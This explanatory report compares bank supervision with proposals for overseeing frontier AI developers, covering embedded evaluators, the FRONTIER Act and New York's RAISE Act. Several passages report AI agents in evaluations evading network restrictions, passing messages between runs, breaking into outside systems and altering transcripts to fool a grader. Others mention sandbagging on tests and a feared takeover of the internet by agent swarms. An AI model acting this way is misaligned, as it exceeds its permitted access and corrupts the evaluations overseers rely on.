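# Using Financial Regulation as a Model for Governing Advanced AI: Supervision, Disclosure, Audits, Stress Tests and Sandboxes

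## What financial regulators do, and why people want the same for AI

Financial regulation is the set of rules, inspections and penalties that governments apply to banks, securities firms and the markets they trade in. In the United States, much of it grew out of emergencies. National bank regulation began as a by-product of the Civil War, the Federal Reserve followed in 1913, and Congress responded to the bank failures of the Great Depression with the Banking Act of 1933, which introduced federal deposit insurance (Armour, Awrey and colleagues, *Principles of Financial Regulation*, 2016). The stock market crash of 1929 led to two securities laws, in 1933 and 1934, and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces them.

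Since 2023, and far more often in 2026, people inside and outside the AI industry have proposed financial-style regulation for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Whether that makes sense depends on what the financial rules are for.

### Three problems in finance

A bank keeps the profit if a risky loan pays off, but if the bank collapses, much of the loss falls on people who had no say in the loan. Economists call such a cost an externality. In *The Economic Rationale for Financial Regulation*, Llewellyn (1999) gave the standard argument that when a bank's failure costs society more than it costs the bank, the bank will take more risk than it would if it bore the whole loss. In *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025) put the American toll of the 2008 crisis at nearly 9 million jobs, 8 million foreclosed homes and $17 trillion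 of household wealth. The main remedy is the capital requirement, a rule that a bank must fund a minimum share of its assets with its owners' money, so that the owners take losses first. Stress tests, which US regulators first ran on the largest banks in 2009, estimate whether a bank's capital would last through a severe recession.

Banks also know things that nobody else knows. A depositor cannot tell whether the loans behind a savings account are sound, and Llewellyn points out that even full information on the day of signing would not be enough, because the bank can become riskier afterwards. Finance responds to this problem in two ways. Securities law relies on mandatory disclosure, which makes companies publish information, has independent auditors check that the accounts are true, and then leaves investors to protect themselves. Banking law expects that depositors will not study a balance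 sheet at all, so it relies on supervision, which is continuing oversight by officials who can see non-public information and use their own judgment to demand changes. The difference matters for AI because someone whose hospital is shut down by a cyberattack never chose to deal with the AI developer, and so is in a worse position than either the investor or the depositor.

Outside checkers can have conflicts of interest. Before 2008, investors in mortgage securities relied on credit rating agencies. The underwriters who packaged the securities paid the agencies and could shop around for the best rating. Armour and colleagues note that many of the ratings turned out to be seriously wrong.

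Regulators also guard against contagion, in which trouble at one bank spreads to others. A bank with $100 of loans, $92 of deposits and $8 of its owners' money is solvent. But depositors can withdraw whenever they like, and the bank pays them in the order they arrive, so even a rumour of trouble makes it sensible to withdraw early. To pay them, the bank has to sell loans quickly to buyers who want a discount because they can't judge the loans' quality. If it sells $50 of loans at 80 cents on the dollar, it loses $10, which is more than the owners put in, and the bank is now insolvent. Depositors at other banks notice and may withdraw their money too. Deposit insurance and emergency lending by the central bank exist to prevent such runs and stop them spreading. Officials also watch for systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads through a whole system.

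Financial regulators divide their work into three areas. Conduct regulation governs how a firm treats its customers. Microprudential regulation aims to keep each firm sound. Macroprudential regulation looks across the industry for risks that build up in many firms at once. Before 2008, the weakness was in macroprudential oversight. Banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them around the world. This linked the big institutions to one another, largely outside the rules written for banks, while policymakers assumed it was spreading the risk.

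The evidence that supervision works is fairly good. Barr cites research by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser finding that more closely supervised US banks have steadier income and fewer loan losses, and are just as profitable. But Llewellyn reports an old and serious objection from the economist George Benston, who argued that financial rules mostly serve governments and the regulated firms, above all by keeping competitors out. A related worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve or defer to the industry it oversees. Llewellyn was friendlier to regulation than Benston, but worried that consumers ask for too much of it because they think it is free. Regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test new products for a limited time under a regulator's eye, sometimes with relaxed rules, are one attempt to reduce the cost of regulation.

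### What people fear from frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these companies by the computing power used to train a model, often combined with a revenue threshold. Both are proxies for danger, which is hard to see in advance. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined frontier models as ones that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It included possible dangers because many of the safeguards it proposed would have to start before anyone knew whether a model had such capabilities. Its examples were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, spreading personally tailored disinformation, and evading human control through deception.

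Developers run model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI uses one called ExploitGym to measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The best-known example so far of AI systems slipping out of control came from this kind of testing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got round network restrictions, passed messages between runs that should have stayed separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps. According to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* in The American Conservative, the agents apparently believed that Hugging Face held some of the answers to the test, and they tried to fool the automated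 grader by altering the transcripts of their actions. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

People have also misused AI deliberately. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described people who had used Claude for activities including weapons development, cyber operations, surveillance and fraud.

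### From the 2023 proposals to the rush of 2026

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues asked for three things familiar from bank regulation: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting duties so that officials could see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards, either through a supervisory authority with power to punish or through licences. That summer, seven American AI companies agreed with the White House to regulate themselves. A month later, INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* made the comparison with finance explicit. It argued that self-regulation was necessary but not enough, and suggested bank-style licensing and mandatory stress tests among the options.

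By June 2026 a frontier developer was asking for much of this itself. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a framework that went beyond existing California and New York law by adding regular risk reports and reviews by independent evaluators. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons were that AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what more capable agents might do. The first step in his plan was to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access inside each company, similar to what bank examiners have. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Other proposals from 2026 would copy FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American securities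 brokers.

Starting with voluntary supervision of AI would have a precedent in finance. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks being supervised, and that legislation made it binding only later.

### The argument for the analogy

The case for borrowing from finance rests on four premises:

1. The firms are private and know far more about their products than any official does.
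2. The products change faster than legislatures can write rules.
3. When something goes badly wrong, outsiders bear much of the loss.
4. A small number of large firms account for most of the danger.

If all four hold, it makes sense to have expert officials stay in regular contact with a few companies and use their discretion, instead of trying to write everything into a statute. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reach a similar position on AI in *From Principles to Rules*, where they assume that regulators have limited expertise and information and are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to prescribe them in detail.

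The premise about knowledge is the easiest to accept. INSEAD Knowledge notes that finance and AI both rely on opaque mathematical models that executives barely understand and that boards and regulators understand even less. This gap in understanding is wider in AI, which strengthens the case for supervision but also makes it harder to staff.

Smaller firms can also create systemic risk. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank were both below the size at which the Federal Reserve applies its strictest scrutiny, yet their failures put the financial system at risk. A smaller AI company whose product is used in critical infrastructure could do the same. A regulator that oversees only a handful of firms is also easier to capture, because it depends on them for information and often for staff. The American Conservative argued in October 2026 that Amodei's plan would produce an AI cartel by imposing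 burdens that only rich, established companies could carry. In August, Fortune (2026) had reported a dispute over whether regulation always ends in capture, in which Amodei answered that "it's complicated and really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". That is a fair response to the general complaint, but it doesn't defend any particular proposal against it.

An opposite danger gets less attention. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, warns that officials with this much access could use safety reporting to coerce developers or to punish companies that have fallen out of political favour. Mehta's suggested remedies include legal limits on what officials may do with the data, and expiry dates, so that the scheme ends unless legislators renew it.

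### Where the analogy breaks

Financial losses can all be measured in money, so a supervisor can add a bad mortgage in Ohio to a bad bond in Frankfurt and compare the total with the bank's capital. Accounting also has a built-in check, because assets must equal liabilities plus the owners' stake, so a false entry in one place has to show up somewhere else. AI has no common unit for comparing skill at hacking with skill at virology and, as Mehta says, no accounting identity to audit. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, defines catastrophic risk with separate thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and more than $1 billion in damage, without converting one into the other. Even with a common unit, banks have gamed the measurements by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. International standards now stop a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted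 assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard method gives.

Bank failures also give supervisors a long record against which to check their methods. INSEAD Knowledge wrote in 2023 that AI had no data on past crises. That is a little less true now. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. But these were near misses, so they provide little evidence of how often a catastrophe would follow. Even a long record can mislead. Investors before 2008 relied on American house prices moving locally, which they no longer did once securitisation had joined the local markets together.

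Testing an AI model also differs from inspecting a bank because the model can distort its own results. Bankers may tidy up their books before an inspection, but a bad loan stays bad whether or not an examiner is looking at it. An AI model can recognise that it is being tested and deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, even if nobody at the company intends it.

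If other measures fail in a financial crisis, a central bank can create money and lend it until the panic stops. Mehta points out that no equivalent exists for a misaligned AI system that has already spread, so precautions taken beforehand matter more. Mehta also raises a serious objection to the analogy: regulators could adopt banking's ratios and tiers without the conditions that make them work, which would falsely reassure the public. The reply is that regulators should copy what each tool does rather than its form.

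### Four questions for any borrowed tool

To judge whether a tool from financial regulation serves the same function for AI, it helps to ask what the tool measures, who supplies the information, what the regulator can compel, and how fast the rules can change.

A capital ratio comes close to measuring what the regulator cares about, which is whether the bank can absorb a loss. The number of hours spent testing an AI model, or of documents published, measures effort. Effort may correlate with safety, but someone has to show that it does.

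Regulators can get information about a company from the company itself, from a checker it pays, or from their own inspections. The credit rating agencies show what can go wrong when a company pays its checker. AI adds a further complication, because much of the evidence comes from the model's behaviour.

Many proposals for governing AI include little power to compel developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most frontier developers, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Bank supervisors can do much more, but US regulators are scaling back the supervision that some people want to copy for AI. In late 2025 Barr objected to plans to cut the Federal Reserve Board's supervision staff by 30% by the end of 2026, and to a proposal by two other US bank regulators to narrow the grounds on which examiners may order a bank to fix a problem.

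Keeping up with AI may be the hardest test for regulation modeled on finance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. Credit booms take years to build, while Mehta estimates that the AI cycle takes weeks to quarters. Bank regulators have had trouble keeping up even within their own field. ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026) reported in May that US agencies had amended their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of mathematical models to clarify that it does not cover generative AI or AI agents. Detailed rules are easier to enforce but go out of date sooner, so Schuett and colleagues would begin with broad principles and close oversight, then write more specific rules as understanding improves. Anthropic's June framework would also let the rules' coverage change over time.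 The Decoder reported that officials would review the thresholds at least once a year and eventually base them on what models can do rather than on computing power, since the computing power needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall.

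## Bank examiners and embedded evaluators inside AI companies

American officials have supervised banks closely since the Civil War, and Dario Amodei cited bank supervision as the precedent in September 2026 when he proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier AI company. An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. The evaluator's daily work would be much like a bank examiner's, since both read internal documents, talk to staff and ask how people reached their decisions. The two jobs differ in what happens after an examiner or evaluator finds a problem.

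### How examiners get a bank to change course

Three US federal agencies conduct most bank examinations: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks, the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). They visit small banks every year or so, while the largest banks have examiners working inside them all year. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight most important bank groups.

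The process runs roughly like this:

1. Examiners gather information. Large banks send them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and examiners can ask for other documents and question anyone from the board down.
2. They give the bank confidential ratings. Most banks get a score from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failing) on their capital, assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements. A bank may not publish its score, partly because a bad one could start a run.
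3. They write formal findings. A "matter requiring attention" tells the bank to fix something, and a "matter requiring immediate attention" is the urgent version.
4. If the bank doesn't fix it, the agency escalates, usually to a written agreement and then to a binding order with penalties behind it.
5. If the bank is beyond saving, the authority that chartered it closes it and the FDIC takes over.

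Supervisors can order a bank to drop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers, according to Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school. CNBC published her comments in September, and iFeng's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026) retold them in Chinese. In a famous case from 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets after its staff had opened millions of accounts that customers never asked for. The cap stayed in place until 2025.

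Agencies rarely go that far. Most supervision happens in the first three steps, through questions and letters that the public never sees. Banks take the letters seriously because they know the agencies can escalate.

That arrangement gives a lot of power to people whom outsiders can't easily check. Margaret Tahyar, a lawyer who advises banks, made this complaint to Congress in April 2025, arguing that examiners used to do mainly quantitative work but now judge the quality of a bank's governance and management, which leaves much more to personal opinion (Tahyar, 2025). Because the process is also secret, it is hard for Congress or the public to hold anyone responsible for a bad judgment. The same objection would apply to a supervisor of AI companies, probably more strongly, because there is less agreement about what good management of AI risk looks like.

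### Does watching banks make them safer?

Simply comparing closely and loosely supervised banks would be misleading, because examiners spend more time on the banks that worry them. Two studies work around this problem.

Federal Reserve economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied how savings and loan associations, or thrifts, behaved after losing their examiners. In 1983 the agency that supervised thrifts moved a district office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. About three-quarters of the supervisory staff quit instead of moving, and examinations in the district fell by roughly 30% over the next year. The rules hadn't changed, and thrifts elsewhere still had their usual examiners, so those thrifts could serve as a comparison group. The thrifts that lost their examiners grew faster, made riskier loans, relied more on low-quality capital and were later more likely to fail. The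 failures are harder to attribute to the loss of examiners than the earlier risk-taking is, because Texas, the largest state in the district, had an oil and property bust in the same decade.

The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and data on examiners' working hours show that the largest few banks in each district get extra attention. A bank may therefore get more attention than one of the same size in another district. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, whose results Barr cites, matched and compared such banks. The banks that got more attention had the steadier results that Barr described, without lower profits or slower growth, and suffered less in downturns. Barr adds that research links enforcement actions to lower systemic risk.

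Both studies compare many institutions over many years. Nobody will be able to repeat them with only a handful of frontier developers, and loan losses are far more common than the AI catastrophes people worry about. The banking evidence supports the modest claim that closely supervised firms take fewer risks with little loss of profit. It doesn't show how often supervisors would catch a rare disaster before it happened.

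### Silicon Valley Bank: seen and not stopped

The best-documented recent failure of supervision involved Silicon Valley Bank, whose assets tripled between 2019 and 2021 to more than $200 billion. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money before others did. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, recalls that officials feared a much wider run on mid-sized banks and spent the weekend preparing extraordinary measures to limit it.

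Barr led the Federal Reserve's review, which came out that April. Its findings suggest that access may not be the main problem. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, the risk that caused its failure, in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding on the subject until November 2022. When the bank collapsed, they had not finished lowering its rating for that risk, and an agreement meant to make it fix its management problems was still in preparation. Barr partly blamed a change in the Federal Reserve's own policy in the years before, which had made examiners feel they needed more evidence before they could act.

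The examiners had access, legal power through their agency, and a fair idea of what was wrong, but they were too slow to insist on a fix. An AI supervisor with a weaker legal position and a faster-moving subject would have to act sooner.

Some of this slowness may come from capture. An official who works beside the same bankers for years can start to see things their way, and may hope to work for them. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its staff had missed so much before the crisis. Beim found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant to press their concerns. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook who has proposed bank-style supervision for AI, concedes that pressure from banks can distort examiners' judgment. As one defence against capture, the OCC rotates lead examiners, who can stay at one bank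 for no more than five years.

Regulators tightened supervision after the 2023 bank failures, then changed direction under President Trump. Reuters' *US regulators cancel bank exams as Trump rollback gathers pace* (2025) drew on interviews with more than half a dozen industry executives, who said that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had postponed, narrowed or cancelled examinations. Examiners were also sending fewer formal notices and more informal requests. Regulators argue that supervision had moved away from the financial risks that cause banks to fail, and most of the cuts affected subjects such as climate risk and reputation. Their argument is reasonable, since a classic financial risk caused Silicon Valley Bank's failure. But some of the narrowed examinations covered core banking issues, and agencies cancelled some examinations only because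 they had lost staff.

The staff cuts and tighter limits on examiners that Barr objected to in late 2025 pushed in the same direction. By October 2026, the dispute had extended to AI. *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* (Jon Hill, 2026) reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that raise the threshold for criticising a bank, arguing that they could hinder efforts to counter AI-enabled threats.

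### The Hugging Face break-in and what followed

OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that this happened in an internal evaluation "which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but they hacked targets nobody had given them.

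In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried most about how the agents behaved together, describing them as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The damage was minor, but he feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more skilled swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also warned AI companies, including his own, against treating the episode as OpenAI's problem alone, because milder versions had happened across the industry.

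The trouble that led to the break-in started during a test of an unreleased model, so an evaluator who arrived shortly before a product launch would have come too late. An outsider with continuing access might have asked about the traffic that OpenAI's engineers saw in May, or might have misread it as they did.

Amodei published his plan on September 12. In its first step, embedded evaluators would check whether each company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. In later steps, companies in democratic countries would adopt common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and then there would be an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require other companies to do the same. Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea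 for OpenAI, and within weeks the largest US AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside evaluators.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have set up

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were working inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the evaluators have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, material covered by legal privilege or the architecture of the models. Staff may otherwise talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks.

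Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may publicly say it considers a redaction unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the top one. In the bottom tier, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more than SecureBio does and can publish without permission, but they don't get an employee's access.

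These terms came out of hard bargaining. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. The fear has some basis, since an evaluator may work for several competing companies, and details of how a company trains a model can be both commercially valuable and relevant to the model's safety. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's answer is partly to isolate the team, so that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Anthropic may also share architectural details case by case when the stakes justify it.

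OpenAI has moved more slowly and with more conflict. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Whoever is right, evaluators depend on employees being willing to talk to them. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff the day before Anthropic's announcement.

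Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that just keeping up with the documents would take most of their time. The Federal Reserve's teams of 15 to 20 are larger, but not vastly larger. A more important difference may be that bank examiners receive standard reports and use established methods, while METR's people have to design many of their own tests as they go.

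The tests also have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it was very difficult to show that results mean much outside the settings in which researchers obtained them (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that tests become less accurate as they move from a single model to a system of many agents. Working inside the company should help evaluators somewhat. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security firm XBOW, told CNBC that testing a model from outside can reveal whether it is able to do something dangerous, but that judging the whole system may require access to its instructions, its tools and permissions, and logs of what it tried to do. Even with that access, evaluators may not test the combination of conditions that makes the system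 dangerous.

### Is an evaluator without a veto worth having?

This table compares a US bank examiner with the METR team at Anthropic.

| | Bank examiner | METR team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Federal or state law | Agreement with the company |
| Who selects them | A government agency | Anthropic |
| What they can see | Almost any record or employee | Internal systems and staff, except customer data, privileged material and model architecture |
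| What they can publish | Very little, since ratings and most findings are secret | Their own conclusions, with limited redactions |
| Can they require a fix? | Yes, through their agency | No |
| Can they stop a product or limit growth? | Yes, through their agency | No |
| Can they close the firm? | Their agency or the chartering authority can, in extreme cases | No |

Hill thinks the last three rows are decisive. If an AI company picks the evaluators, controls what they see and is free to ignore them, she told CNBC, they look a lot like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic can set up without the government's help. She suspects that the companies mainly want somebody to look inside and tell the public that everything is fine. If they really believe AI could destroy society, they should want an independent supervisor who can stop them.

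Deborah Raji, who researches algorithm audits at the University of California, Berkeley, objects more to the choice of evaluator. METR has faced allegations of financial, ideological and personal ties to the labs, it hires from them, and it has almost no duty to rotate its staff. Joe Benton, for example, had recently left Anthropic for METR to work on embedded assessments of AI risk. Raji credits METR with being open about its contract with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. But according to iFeng, she added that the contract also shows that OpenAI controlled the scope of the inquiry, what investigators could see and which findings they could publish. In her view, a body independent of the companies should decide who qualifies as an evaluator, as regulators do for bank examiners, and where the findings go.

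Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making promises verifiable, and the reply to Hill is that their main purpose was never to stop a company from acting. If three companies agree to slow down, each has a strong motive to cheat and strongly suspects that the others are cheating, but none can let a rival in to look. An evaluator whom all three trust can tell each of them, without needing a veto, that the others are keeping their word. The evaluator does need enough access to notice a breach and the freedom to report it. The METR arrangement is better on both counts than an ordinary compliance department, whose staff answer to the company and can't publish what they find.

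The right to publish also matters more in AI than in banking. Bank examiners keep their findings secret because publicity could set off a run that destroys a solvent bank. AI companies have no depositors, so evaluators can use publicity to make up for some of the power they lack. Ziegler agreed that evaluators have no veto but said they can still force a company to make an informed decision before a release.

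This is a good reply, but it works only for promises that companies have already made, and only while they continue to let the evaluators in. Anthropic volunteered for this arrangement. A company that expected bad findings could decline, or choose friendlier evaluators. Amodei accepts part of this criticism, which is why he wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory.

### Three designs for supervision by law

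The fullest legal case is Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, which defines supervision as the power to obtain non-public information combined with the power to use discretion in acting on it. As with a licence, a statute would forbid a company to do certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless it submitted to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports, and could then request more documents or sit in on meetings.

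At first, supervisors might do little except pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, demand changes to a model or, at the extreme, revoke a licence. Wills sees this as a way to prepare for risks that may never arrive, without writing strict rules against them now. Supervisors would also learn about capabilities that a company was using internally but hadn't announced, which product-by-product approval would miss.

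Wills acknowledges that supervisors earn much less than the people they supervise and could become deferential. They could also be arbitrary, or so zealous that they hold back useful products. The secrets they collect would also make them a target for hackers.

Hill and Wills disagree, in effect, about whether standards must come before discretion. Wills values discretion because nobody knows enough to write detailed rules. Hill says discretion doesn't work without standards, because an examiner needs law that defines what is forbidden, where judgment begins and what follows from a serious finding. Bank examiners enforce a very broad standard, that a bank must not be run in an "unsafe or unsound" way, but they can interpret it using capital ratios and a long history of cases. AI supervisors would start with neither. That doesn't rule out Wills's proposal, since banking also had to develop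 its standards, but it does suggest that early AI supervisors should be slow to punish and should publish their reasoning quickly so that companies and courts can use it.

Two legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School have also proposed bank supervision as the best model. *Experts Everywhere*, a post on the blog A Plebe's Site that attacks the idea, quotes their argument that banks are too complex for legislation alone, too important to leave to the market and too changeable for the one-time approval that drug regulators give. Banks also tell supervisors things they could never safely publish, and AI companies might do the same. Industry fees could pay for the new supervisor. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, while its expert staff would have some protection from daily politics.

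The blog replies that examiners sat inside American banks and still missed the most basic error, borrowing short and lending long, and that a government with a poor record against Chinese spies should not hold AI companies' secrets. The first objection is only partly answered by the Silicon Valley Bank review, which found that examiners noticed the problem there but failed to make the bank fix it. The espionage worry is harder to dismiss. Wills shares it, and Anthropic won't routinely show its model architecture even to six people who work in its own offices.

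Hughes, writing in the Financial Times, wants a team of resident supervisors at every frontier developer from the early design of a model onward. They would oversee annual tests against scenarios the company hadn't seen. A new Office of AI Supervision would write the binding rules, and Congress would limit the office to model safety. Hughes thinks lawmakers failed to regulate social media because they tried to deal with everything at once, from teenagers' mental health to privacy.

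To limit capture, Hughes would shorten the OCC's five-year limit for lead examiners to three years, because AI changes so fast. But examiners learn over time how a particular company works and whom to ask, and each replacement has to start again. There are also few frontier developers to rotate between and few people with the skills to examine them. Three years still seems a sensible guess, since the products will have changed greatly by then.

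### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The bill in Congress closest to these ideas is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced on July 23, 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places greater duties on larger developers. The top tier covers companies that, together with their affiliates, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years.

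Each company in that tier would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would continuously assess whether the company's precautions were adequate. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.

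The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, which no embedded evaluator can do. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on fresh findings. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

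The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set the kind of legal standard Hill demands, but a loose one. It treats a company's precautions as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Nobody knows how to calculate this, and the bill would leave verifiers to propose their own metrics when they apply for a licence. The Under Secretary would decide whether those metrics were good enough.

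Hughes raises a different objection, that companies would hire their own verifiers, as banks' underwriters hired the credit rating agencies before 2008, and that no public supervisor would sit inside the labs. The bill does address this conflict of interest by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to disclose their sources of funding. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. The rating agencies never faced such a direct penalty. But the penalty could lead verifiers to protect themselves by reporting every problem they can think of, which may make the serious ones easier to miss.

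Under the bill's original text, the government could fine a company for breaking its reporting duties and halt a model when catastrophe was imminent, but it had no obvious way to make a company fix a serious weakness that was not yet an emergency. Bank examiners routinely require such fixes. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, asked for this earlier power on the day the bill was introduced. Trahan addressed the point on November 19 by outlining revisions that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Silicon Valley Bank is a reminder that officials must also be willing to use such a power early.

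A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, began inside a test with an unreleased model, so the bill apparently wouldn't cover it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders do extend to development and internal use.

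In November, Amodei (2026) went further than he had in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The legislation would also let the government block risky training. If Congress adopted all of it, evaluators still could not stop anything themselves, but they would report to someone who could, much as bank examiners do.

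It is uncertain whether Congress will adopt any of it. Obernolte told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's revisions would allow stronger state laws, but the full text was still unpublished in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Democrats may prefer to wait and write a tougher law.

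## New York puts AI developers under its financial regulator

While Congress was still debating the FRONTIER Act, New York gave oversight of AI developers to the Department of Financial Services (DFS or NYDFS), the agency that supervises its banks and insurers. It did so through the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, whose duties begin on January 1, 2027, so there are no results to judge yet. The law adopts many of the paperwork requirements of bank regulation but gives DFS few of the powers that bank regulators have.

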